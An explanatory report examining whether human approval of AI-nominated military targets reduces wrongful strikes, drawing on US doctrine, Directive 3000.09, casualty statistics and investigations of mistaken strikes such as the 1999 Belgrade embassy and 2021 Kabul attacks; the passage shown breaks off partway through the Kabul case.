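# Does human approval of AI-selected military targets reduce wrongful strikes?

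## What does a human in the loop of AI targeting do, and what counts as a wrongful strike?

Targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, when, and with which weapon. In a large military, this work involves intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders, many of whom see the target only on a screen. Software now does much of the searching. Programs that use artificial intelligence (AI) sort satellite images, intercepted communications and other data to pick out people or objects that the force might attack. These programs are decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets but leave the decision to attack to a person. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

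Armed forces that use decision-support systems usually respond to concerns about error by saying that a person makes the decision. In the spring of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, CNN, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). In this arrangement, usually called a human in the loop, no attack goes ahead until a person, the reviewer, approves it. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether it is enough depends largely on what the reviewer is able to examine.

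### One target, from detection to assessment

US joint doctrine divides targeting into six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, analysing capabilities, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. NATO's version is similar. Because staffs move back and forth between the phases, the process is easier to understand by following a single target. Suppose an army suspects that a workshop on the edge of a town assembles rockets.

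The first step is detection. Drones and satellites photograph the town, and image-recognition software marks shapes that resemble military trucks or launchers. The analyst sees a box around a shape, perhaps with a confidence score. She probably does not see the thousands of frames in which the software marked nothing, so she may never notice a launcher or a school bus that it missed.

Next, someone has to establish what the building is. Software can compare the images with a reference library and check them against data from other sensors. The analyst sees pictures, summaries of intercepted calls and a database entry describing the building as a military workshop. Agreement among these items is weaker evidence than it seems if they are all based on the same old entry.

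The workshop then becomes a nomination, which is a proposal by a person or a machine to attack something. Software can rank it against other candidates and pass it along. In a demonstration that Lyngaas describes, the Pentagon's chief AI officer showed the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, moving potential targets into a "workflow" for military leaders. People had previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems. At this stage, people read a target folder with a location, a description and a reason to attack. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page US manual with rules for compiling these folders, which warns in bold type that careless target development can have strategic repercussions.

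A military lawyer reviews the target folder. Software can check the coordinates against the no-strike list, a register of protected sites such as hospitals and schools. The lawyer can judge whether a rocket workshop is a lawful target, but mostly has to accept the intelligence staff's judgment that this building is one.

Planners also estimate the harm to civilians. A program can model a bomb's blast, combine it with figures for how many people are nearby at a particular hour, and show the planner the result as a number and a circle on a map. The estimate covers people around the target. If the army has misjudged the building, its occupants may be counted as enemy workers or not counted at all, and the estimate will look reassuring.

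The commander, or a delegate, receives all this as a summary. The reviewer can approve, reject or ask for more information, but may have little time to ask. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who led US Central Command, said his command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours.

During the attack, software may time the release and guide the weapon. A pilot may have a live picture and can still break off if children walk into the target area. The crew of a ship that fires a cruise missile from far away may have no picture. Software then compares images from before and after the strike. A collapsed roof confirms a hit but gives the analyst little evidence of who was inside. A strike on the wrong building can therefore be recorded as a success until someone on the ground reports otherwise.

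### Time, and the power to say no

The workshop is a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance and can study for days or months. A dynamic target, such as a truck that leaves the workshop with something long under a tarpaulin, appears while an operation is under way. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes* shows that its doctrine covers the two in separate sections. For the truck, fewer people may have to complete the same steps in minutes, relying mostly on live video. Records about a deliberate target are more likely to be out of date, while with a dynamic target people are more likely to misread an ambiguous picture because they are rushed.

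Kinds of human control differ most clearly in what happens when the person does nothing. If a person must approve, doing nothing means no attack. If a person can only veto (a "human on the loop"), the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes in time, so it can proceed because the operator is distracted or a data link is broken. With an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises, the last human decision is to activate it. A July 2026 article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticized people for routinely conflating such categories.

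US doctrine already extends beyond the first kind. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting manual but did not publish it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News article that draws on reporters' review of the text, says the manual describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." Monitoring sounds much more like a veto than like approval. The manual also says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official was describing the present, so this can be true alongside what the manual envisions for the future.

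Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* draw the line elsewhere, between AI that supports the kill chain (the sequence from detection to attack) and AI that controls it. This distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply when software nominates targets and a reviewer accepts nearly all of them, because the reviewer keeps the formal power to refuse while the software in effect chooses the targets.

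### Wrongful strikes and their causes

A wrongful strike is an attack on friendly forces, or on a person or object that was not a valid military target, made in the mistaken belief that the target was valid. Calling a strike wrongful does not imply that anyone is guilty. A wrongful strike could happen at the workshop in several ways.

- **Misidentification** means taking a civilian, a civilian object or a friendly unit for an enemy target. Here an analyst, or the software, takes gas cylinders for rocket bodies.
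- **An outdated record** is harder to spot. The army's enemy did build rockets there, but left last year, and a clinic moved in. The building still matches the photograph in the folder.
- **Wrong coordinates** spoil a correct identification. Rockets are in the workshop, someone transposes two digits, and the bomb lands on a house down the road.
- **Friendly fire** is a category of victim more than a mechanism. A patrol from the attacker's own side has occupied the yard, and any of the other errors, or ignorance of where the patrol is, can bring the bomb down on it.

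Approval protects against some of these errors much better than others. A reviewer who takes a second look at good images may notice the gas cylinders, but will probably not discover the clinic unless the folder shows the date of the last check or the reviewer consults something outside the folder. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that software could help, for example by checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. The reviewer can catch transposed digits in the folder only by comparing them with the picture, and has no chance to catch digits that someone mistypes after approval.

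Suppose instead that the workshop does make rockets, and the bomb hits it and kills a family next door, which the planners knew might happen. This strike is not wrongful in the sense used here, because the attackers were right about the target. Deaths that they foresaw and accepted should be counted separately. A combined count would obscure what a reviewer can do, because spotting a factual error is different from refusing to accept foreseen deaths.

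### What the law asks of whoever approves

The law of armed conflict places three main duties on the approver. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take feasible precautions requires attackers to do what is practicable to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties and addresses parts of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States has never ratified the treaty but accepts the core duties.

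The law has no formula for what is excessive. It allows commanders a margin of judgement and holds them to the standard of a reasonable commander with the information available at the time. A commander who bombs the clinic after carefully checking good but wrong intelligence may therefore have acted lawfully even though the strike was wrongful. Conversely, an attack on a real rocket workshop is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths are excessive.

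The law still holds commanders responsible when forces use AI, but it sets no other explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use it, Lyngaas writes. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel in the office of the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, told him that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, and by extension on any AI system and its output. A commander who does not know how often the software errs will find that hard to answer. Corn was speaking about the US strike that hit an elementary school in Iran in February 2026. In May it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role in that error.

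### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgment

The main US policy on human control of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary doesn't define that phrase, but the surrounding rules give it some content. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or obtain further input. Operators must have training and an interface they can readily understand. These rules don't require a person to approve each target.

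The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a human in the loop. The think tank CSIS made the same point about the earlier version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Neither version contains the phrase "human in the loop". A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the department "maintains" in the directive that a human operator has always been in the loop, but the text makes no such commitment. The directive does require senior officials to approve most types of autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but those officials do not review individual targets. Non-lethal systems and some supervised defensive ones are exempt.

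Human approval of individual targets is part of the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only what an operator has selected. Software may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, and time the shot, but the operator must decide which targets to attack. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, so a single decision can cover many objects.

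Two features of the directive matter for mistaken strikes. First, it excludes systems that are not weapons, which arguably leaves out a program that lists targets at a headquarters and fires nothing. Maven is such a program, and so, according to press accounts, is Lavender, which Israel used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Second, the directive is meant to make "unintended engagement" less likely, which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, along with unacceptable collateral damage. That definition fits a stray missile, but it fits the clinic case poorly because the commander meant to hit that building and was wrong about what it was.

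Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the directive had changed little from its 2012 predecessor and was an inadequate response to the risks. Britain's wording is no more precise. The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, gives it as "appropriate human oversight".

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned about any revision that would shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, he also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early October 2026, though it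 may have revised the directive without publishing it, since it changed the targeting manual quietly in April.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Whatever the rules require, the reviewer still has to decide how far to trust the software. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Suppose the software rates the former workshop as a rocket site with 94 per cent confidence, but the latest image shows an ambulance in the yard. The reviewer sees the score, glances at the image and approves. The Pentagon's April manual tells forces to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, Bloomberg News reported.

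Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. In another version of the example, the software detects people coming and going at the building during clinic hours and recommends dropping the nomination. The commander remembers that the program once misidentified a tractor as a launcher, trusts his own reading of the site and orders the strike. His decision causes a wrongful strike that the software's advice would have prevented. Correcting one tendency can worsen the other, since a reviewer who has heard many warnings about faulty software may dismiss its advice when it is right.

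### Three arrangements to compare

Targeting can be done by people alone, by a machine with a human reviewer, or by a machine alone. In the first, analysts find and nominate targets and a commander approves them, so human approval is already part of targeting without AI. In the second, software does much of the finding and ranking, and a person must accept each nomination before an attack. In the third, the machine selects and attacks targets after it is activated.

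Measuring the effect of a reviewer's approval would require comparing the machine with a reviewer to the same machine without one, on the same targets. Comparing the machine and reviewer to people working without the software would show whether an army makes fewer wrongful strikes after adopting it. A reviewer might reject half of the machine's wrong nominations, but the army could still hit more wrong targets than before if the software nominates enough additional ones.

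## How often do human crews and commanders strike the wrong target?

Whether software with a human reviewer is an improvement depends on how often people attack the wrong target without the software. No armed force appears to have published that figure, but officials, analysts and journalists have made a few related counts for other purposes. Most concern US forces, because the United States is one of very few countries whose military regularly reports the civilians it kills. People chose and approved the targets in these wars, so the counts cover mistakes that human approval did not prevent.

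### Friendly fire

Friendly fire is the easiest wrongful strike to count, because an army knows who its own dead are and nobody argues that they were valid targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, 35 of the 148 Americans killed in action (24 per cent) died from friendly fire, according to Deseret News' *Friendly fire killed 35 of 148 Americans in gulf*. Friendly fire also caused 72 of the 467 injuries. Ground units firing on other ground units killed 24 of the 35, in 16 incidents, and attacks from the air killed the other 11, in nine. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) traces one friendly-fire attack by an Apache helicopter mainly to a battalion commander who misread a grid coordinate.

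Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans* reports that the Pentagon first counted 11 American friendly-fire deaths in the Gulf War, in six incidents, and raised the number to 35 after investigators looked for the chemical traces that US munitions leave behind. The military had initially missed two thirds of the deaths, even though it had the bodies and most of the witnesses were on its own side. The 35 exclude nine British soldiers killed by American fire, whom Los Angeles Times' *The Particular Pain of ‘Friendly Fire’* (1991) mentions separately.

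The 24 per cent is a share of American deaths, so it depends heavily on how many Americans the Iraqis killed, which was few. If enemy fire had killed ten times as many, the same 35 deaths would have come to 3 per cent, though US crews would have made just as many mistakes. Comparisons with earlier wars can therefore mislead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* reports that a 1982 Army study of 269 cases put friendly fire at under 2 per cent of all battle casualties, against 17 per cent of the killed and wounded in 1991. In the same article, an Army doctor, Sa'adah, called the 2 per cent figure "nonsense" because surveys of combat casualties had found rates five, possibly ten times as high. For Vietnam, Stars and Stripes' *US military wants to stop friendly fire* (2003) gives 5 to 10 per cent of deaths. Some of the apparent jump in 1991 is therefore probably due to better detection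 and a weak enemy.

A rate per attack would be more useful for judging crews. Allied aircraft flew about 4,500 close air support sorties during the ground war. Dividing the nine air incidents by that number gives one incident per 500 sorties, in the same war that produced the "one in four" figure. This rate is rough because the Apache attack happened a week before the ground war began, and other incidents may also fall outside those sorties.

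### Civilian deaths per attack

Civilian deaths are harder to count because they often happen on ground the attacker does not hold. Larry Lewis, who analyzed civilian casualties for the US military, wrote in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013) that the US-led force in Afghanistan had reliable numbers only from 2009, the eighth year of the war. Getting them took new reporting procedures and dedicated staff to keep count.

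Lewis also found that the number of civilians harmed could fall a good deal without new weapons. Orders in 2005 and 2007 to reduce casualties had not prevented further high-profile incidents. After mid-2009, commanders consistently stressed reducing casualties, rewrote their guidance and changed pre-deployment training. The force then caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to the mission and no apparent rise in friendly losses. Human error rates can therefore change, and it would be unfair to compare an AI system with the force of 2007 if the force of 2010 did better.

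Lewis's best-known result compares drones with crewed aircraft. In Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, drone attacks were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as attacks by crewed aircraft, according to a 2014 study from CNA, the US research organisation where Lewis worked. This was despite a drone crew's ability to watch a house for hours. CNA blamed a failure to recognise and correct problems elsewhere in the targeting process, and said that planning and training matter as well as the aircraft. People flew the drones by remote control and approved the attacks.

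According to a passage from Lewis in *Playing a blinder*, a Geographical Imaginations blog post on drone warfare, drones and crewed aircraft caused about the same number of civilian casualties *per incident*. That average covers only attacks that harmed civilians, so drones can still be more likely to harm civilians in any given attack. Suppose crewed aircraft make 1,000 attacks and drones make 100, and each type harms civilians in ten attacks, with three casualties each time. Both average three casualties per incident, but the chance that an attack harms civilians is 1 per cent for crewed aircraft and 10 per cent for drones.

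The tenfold figure is hard to check because, as Just Security noted, it rests on a classified study whose executive summary is the only public part. The public accounts give a ratio without the underlying rates, and commanders may have sent drones on different missions from crewed aircraft. For Pakistan, CNA used public data to estimate that about 8 per cent of US drone strikes since 2011 had caused civilian casualties, with a sharp fall in 2013. It argued that official US estimates were probably too low because fighters wore no uniforms, attackers misidentified people, assessments from the air missed deaths, and officials defined "civilian" more narrowly than international law does.

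In *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) made the most direct attempt to calculate a rate per strike. After the Islamic State (ISIS) had lost control of them, they went to the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara in northern Iraq, and to Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 sites there that aircraft had hit while ISIS was in control. At each site they interviewed witnesses, searched the debris for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after the strike. They also mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived.

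The Iraqi air force had bombed these places too, so Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates to analysts at the US-led coalition's air base in Qatar. The analysts found a logged coalition strike within 50 metres of 30 sites and called these probable coalition strikes. Six of the 30 had killed civilians, at least 21 people in total. The 50-metre limit was probably too strict. For instance, the nearest strike in the coalition's log was 600 metres from a water plant in Qaiyara, although the coalition had posted a video of a direct hit on the plant. Sixty-five sites had a logged strike within 600 metres, and 15 of those strikes had killed at least 54 civilians in total. In PBS's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign*, Khan said the figure for the whole sample, with both air forces included, was 20 incidents in 103 strikes. All three calculations give a rate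 of roughly one in five.

The coalition said that 89 of more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157. Khan and Gopal's rate is 31 times as high.

The 30 strikes were not a random sample. If they had been, the true rate would probably lie between about 10 and 37 per cent, and even 10 per cent is some 15 times the coalition's rate. The survey may overstate the rate because people lived in all three areas it covered, while the coalition's 14,000 strikes presumably include many on fighters and vehicles far from any house. It may understate the rate because it left out western Mosul, where the toll may have been the worst of the war, and everything after December 2016, when more commanders gained the power to call in strikes. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, argued in 2017 that outside critics often relied on scant information from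 questionable sources. That objection is much stronger against tallies of news reports and social media posts than against people who went to the sites and dug through the rubble.

### Wrong targets and unseen civilians

Some of these deaths came from strikes on valid targets. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law, lists two causes besides misidentification and the harm that planners foresee and accept: people nobody had noticed near the target, and unexpected effects of the weapon, such as the explosion of a hidden arms store. Failing to notice a family next to a real ISIS headquarters is also an error, but the strike still hits a valid target.

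Khan and Gopal looked for the reason behind each strike that killed civilians. They found an ISIS target nearby in about a third of these strikes and could find none in about half. That suggests that roughly one in ten of all strikes killed civilians where there was no target, which is about the closest figure in the public record to a rate of wrongful strikes. The measure is loose. In one case, an informant had reported a mortar under some trees, but fighters had moved it by the time the coalition acted on the report. The survey also counts only strikes that killed civilians, so it leaves out strikes that hit the wrong building when it was empty.

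The Pentagon's files give a very different impression of how common misidentification is. In December 2021 the New York Times published Khan's analysis of them, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. The newspaper had used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of these reports "credible", meaning that the strike more likely than not harmed civilians. Because the files record allegations rather than all strikes, nobody can use them to calculate how often strikes went wrong, only to see what went wrong in the cases that the military accepted.

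Misidentification was a factor in 4 per cent of cases in the Pentagon's records. At the casualty sites that reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Failure to detect civilians was more common. It was a factor in about a fifth of the Pentagon's cases, but at the visited sites it accounted for 37 per cent of credible cases and nearly three quarters of deaths and injuries. These categories overlap because several things often went wrong in the same strike.

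Reporters chose the sites, and they found the exact impact point and survivors at only 35 of the 60 credible ones they visited, so the percentages for the ground visits are based on a few dozen places. There is still good reason to think that the 4 per cent is too low. An analyst who has mistaken a family for fighters will make the same mistake when watching the aftermath on video. Only somebody on the ground is likely to correct it, and across all 1,311 assessments military investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses in two cases. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Lewis and a colleague wrote that one should expect "systematic undercounting of misidentifications" when few troops are on the ground. They cited research in which misidentification was one of the two leading causes of civilian casualties in US operations.

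In its ground sample, the Times found misidentification just as often in deliberate strikes, which made up a minority of the campaign, as in hurried ones. The sample is too small to prove that time makes no difference, but it is evidence against the idea that an unhurried reviewer will catch most errors. Sometimes the extra time did not bring extra evidence. For example, commanders struck two supposed headquarters in Tabqa, Syria, based on single reports that were months old.

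### What unreported strikes do to the rate

In Iraq, the estimated number of deadly strikes on the wrong target depends heavily on whether unreported strikes are counted. The coalition acknowledged that 89 of its 14,000 strikes killed civilians. If misidentification caused 4 per cent of those, as in the Pentagon's files, about four deadly strikes hit the wrong target. If the ground survey's results instead held for the whole campaign, with one strike in five killing civilians and half of those having no target nearby, the number would be 1,400.

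Neither assumption is very believable. As a middle case, suppose that a quarter of the strikes (an arbitrary share) fell on populated places like the three surveyed areas, and that the coalition's figures were right for the rest.

| Assumption about 14,000 strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Of these, strikes on the wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition figures throughout | 89 (0.6%) | about 4 (0.03%) |
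| Survey figures for a quarter, coalition figures for the rest | about 770 (5.5%) | about 350 (2.5%) |
| Survey figures throughout | 2,800 (20%) | 1,400 (10%) |

These rows are illustrations, not estimates of what happened. The 4 per cent comes from files that cover Syria as well as Iraq, and "no target nearby" is a looser test than misidentification. In general, the actual rate equals the recorded rate divided by the share of incidents that are recorded. In the bottom row, the coalition would have recorded 89 of 2,800 deadly strikes, or about 3 per cent.

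A force that gets better at finding its mistakes will seem to make more of them, as the US Army did in 1991. Conversely, if a force brought in AI and dismissed its casualty investigators in the same year, its recorded error rate could fall while its actual rate rose.

### Yemen in 2025

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025, submitted to Congress and made public in August 2026, acknowledges that three air strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians and injured 243. A strike on Ras Isa port on 17 April killed 80 people, one on a migrant detention centre in Saada on 28 April killed 68, and one in the capital, Sanaa, killed five. (The report's text on Saada swaps the numbers of dead and injured, but the total only adds up with 68 dead.) For 2024, the department, then called the Department of Defense, had acknowledged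 two civilian deaths.

These strikes belonged to a seven-week campaign against the Houthis, the Iran-backed group that controls much of northern Yemen. The campaign involved more than 1,000 strikes, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Three deadly strikes in 1,000 is 0.3 per cent, about half the share that the coalition acknowledged in Iraq. But those three killed 153 people, while the coalition acknowledged 466 civilian deaths from its 14,000 strikes in Iraq, so the acknowledged toll per strike was more than four times as high in Yemen. Both comparisons use only official figures.

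Airwars, a London-based group that monitors reports of civilian harm, counted at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents, which would mean that about 3 per cent of strikes killed civilians. Officials were still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen when they compiled the report, so their count may rise. It is unlikely to include people killed in US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Those attacks have killed more than 200 people since September 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *US military operations killed 153 civilians 2025 official says citing Pentagon* (2026). The administration calls the targets "narco-terrorists", and the military command for the region assessed that its operations in 2025 had caused no civilian casualties.

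The Department does not say whether the deaths in Yemen came from mistakes or from accepted risk. Under its own rules, one purpose of an assessment is to find the causes of harm, but the Department describes all three attacks in the same words, as strikes "against a declared hostile force". The units involved interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites, so what follows is inference.

At Ras Isa the aircraft hit the port in a series of strikes, and according to Airwars most of the dead worked there. The port seems to have been the intended target. The planners may have foreseen deaths and accepted them, or badly underestimated how many people were there. Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, called the killings a "monumental mistake", but nothing public shows that the military mistook the port for something else.

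Saada looks more like a wrongful strike. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that Red Cross officials had routinely visited the detention centre and that US Central Command should have known it was off-limits. It is hard to see why planners would knowingly bomb a building full of detained migrants, so they were most likely wrong about what the building was or who was in it. That remains a guess until the Pentagon discloses what it believed it was attacking. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) calls for investigations of both large strikes as possible war crimes.

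The Yemen strikes may also be a poor baseline for people working without AI, because US forces had targeting software by 2025 and the Department does not say in its account of the three strikes whether anyone used it.

### Why no single human error rate exists

Some enemies are much easier to recognise than others. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces mostly faced a uniformed army with military vehicles, generally away from civilian areas, and Lewis judged that this made it easier to tell soldiers from civilians than it had been in Afghanistan. The same pilots would have had different error rates in the two countries. An error rate from one war is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the next. It is an even worse guide to how an AI system compares with people, unless both face similar targets and their mistakes are counted in the same way.

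The meaning of "strike" also varies. When Khan and Gopal asked why a bridge in Qaiyara was missing from the coalition's log, a spokesman said that aircraft had hit several targets within an hour and that the log listed only one. Merging several attacks into one entry shrinks the denominator and can raise or lower the rate, depending on which attacks caused the harm.

The largest gap in these counts is that they include only attacks that were carried out, not those that a reviewer rejected. A commander who turns down a nomination after deciding that the building is a clinic has prevented a wrongful strike, but no casualty record will include it. The records therefore can't be used to calculate the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects. Suppose analysts make 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewer approves all the valid ones and rejects 80 of the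 wrong ones. The force carries out 920 strikes, 20 of them on the wrong target. Another force makes only 920 nominations, 20 of them wrong, and its reviewer approves everything. Both forces have an error rate of about 2 per cent, although the first reviewer caught 80 per cent of the wrong nominations and the second caught none.

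## Why did human approval fail in the best-documented mistaken strikes?

Casualty counts leave out proposed targets that reviewers rejected, but an investigation of a single strike can show what the people who approved it knew. US authorities have published at least part of their findings on six mistaken attacks by American forces. People chose the target in all six, and none of the published findings attributes the mistake to targeting software. In five of them, someone on the attacking side had information that would have exposed the error, or had at least seen a strong sign of it.

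| Strike | Who nominated the target | Who approved it | Fact that would have exposed the error | Did the approver have it? | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Black Hawk helicopters, northern Iraq, 1994 | Lead F-15 pilot | The same pilot | US helicopters were flying in the area | No, but the crew of the radar aircraft did | Minutes, with no need to hurry |
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | CIA | Reviewers at US European Command and the Pentagon | The embassy had moved to that building in 1996 | No, but US officials had visited it there | About three weeks |
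| Canadian troops, Tarnak Farm, Afghanistan, 2002 | F-16 pilot | The same pilot, citing self-defence | Canadians were training there | No, the warning came just after the bomb | A few minutes |
| Three vehicles, Uruzgan, Afghanistan, 2010 | Drone crew | Special Forces commander on the ground | Women and children were on board | No, but analysts watching the video had reported children | Hours |
| Hospital, Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | Gunship crew, from a description by the ground force | US commander on the ground | The building was on the no-strike list | Unclear, but a headquarters had the list | Long enough for the crew to query the target |
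| Car in Kabul, 2021 | Analysts watching drone video | Commander of the strike cell | The driver was an aid worker carrying water | No, and nobody seems to have checked who he was | Eight hours |

### Records that everyone trusted

In March 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, CIA officers began considering bombing the headquarters of a directorate that bought supplies for the Yugoslav military. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but guided bombs need coordinates. None of the three maps they used showed the building, so an intelligence officer in Washington estimated its position with a technique soldiers use to find distant points on the ground.

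The US diplomat Pickering explained the technique to the Chinese government in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999). The officer started from the known addresses of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti, drew parallel lines from them to the boulevard, and wrongly assumed that house numbers ran the same way on both streets. The building the officer picked, about 300 metres from the directorate, was the Chinese embassy. On 7 May a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on it, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff.

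At least five reviews took place between the estimate and the bombing: three meetings at the CIA, one review at US European Command and one at the Pentagon. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), testimony by its director, George Tenet, describes how little these reviews added. Nobody at the three meetings asked how the officer had found the location. Nothing in the target folder indicated that the position was an estimate, so the military reviewers took it as established. Reviewers in Europe compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database, but the database entry came from the same work on the same target, so the check could find little more than a typing error.

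The no-strike list failed for a similar reason. It was not independent of the target databases, and all of them placed the embassy at its old address, about four miles away. If five independent reviews each caught half of all mistakes, about 3 per cent of mistakes would get past all five. But when every review relies on the same wrong entry, five reviews may catch no more mistakes than one would.

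A sixth reviewer with the same databases would almost certainly have approved the target too, though one with other knowledge might not have. The embassy's address was in the phone book, and several US officials knew where it was. Pickering also said that the folder was mistakenly not examined outside the Defense Department, so one planned check never happened. But even a diplomat who had been to the embassy would have had to recognise its roof in a satellite photograph labelled as something else, and nobody was looking for the embassy. It would have been more useful to ask how the CIA knew that this building was the directorate, which any reviewer could have done.

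Reviewers were also confident because so many earlier locations had been right, but that record was weak evidence that this one was. The directorate was the only target the CIA selected in the whole campaign (Los Angeles Times, 1999), and the agency had never before assembled and proposed a complete target folder by itself.

This account comes from the US government, which dropped the bombs. China at first rejected it, arguing that American technology ruled out an accident. The US explanation is detailed and embarrasses several agencies, which makes it more credible. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia*, Hamre (1999), then deputy defense secretary, told Congress that the military could have avoided the accident and blamed a small but important failure in targeting procedures.

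### Ambiguous video and firm expectations

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes and to explain away the rest. It is especially harmful when people interpret surveillance video, because a small grey figure seen from above could be many things and the viewer has to decide which.

On 21 February 2010 a drone crew at an air base in Nevada spotted three vehicles while watching a main road in Uruzgan province. US Special Forces and Afghan soldiers were tracking insurgents about seven miles away. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, the ground commander suspected that the vehicles carried fighters and ordered an attack, and US helicopters fired missiles at them. The passengers were civilians. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23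 dead and 12 injured. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* notes that the exact number of dead remains uncertain, though the US Army made 23 compensation payments for them.

The crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was harmless, according to an Army investigation by General Timothy McHale quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Analysts in Florida watching the same video had reported seeing children. Air Force General Robert Otto separately concluded that the crew's faulty communications had allowed adolescents to be relabeled as "military aged males", according to Type Investigations (2013).

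That change of wording matters for approval because the commander, who was on the ground with his troops, had to decide largely on what the crew told him. Someone who hears only that a convoy holds men of fighting age doesn't learn that another observer saw a child. McHale found that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles.

Two command posts were already responsible for analysing the drone crew's reports and advising the commander, but McHale found that they gave the commander no accurate analysis or options. Another approver who heard the same summary would probably have accepted it too. Someone who watched the video with orders to look for civilians, and who could speak directly to the commander, would have had a much better chance of catching the mistake.

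The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 followed far more surveillance. Three days earlier, a bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. The US military then received intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. Drones spotted a white Corolla going to a place that analysts believed the local branch of Islamic State used, and followed it for about eight hours.

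Analysts interpreted each new observation to fit the warning. They called the driver's route erratic and his driving evasive. Men carefully loaded containers into the car, which suggested explosives to them. A motorcycle appeared nearby. When the car pulled into a courtyard and someone shut the gate, the analysts took the courtyard for a staging point. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the containers held water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

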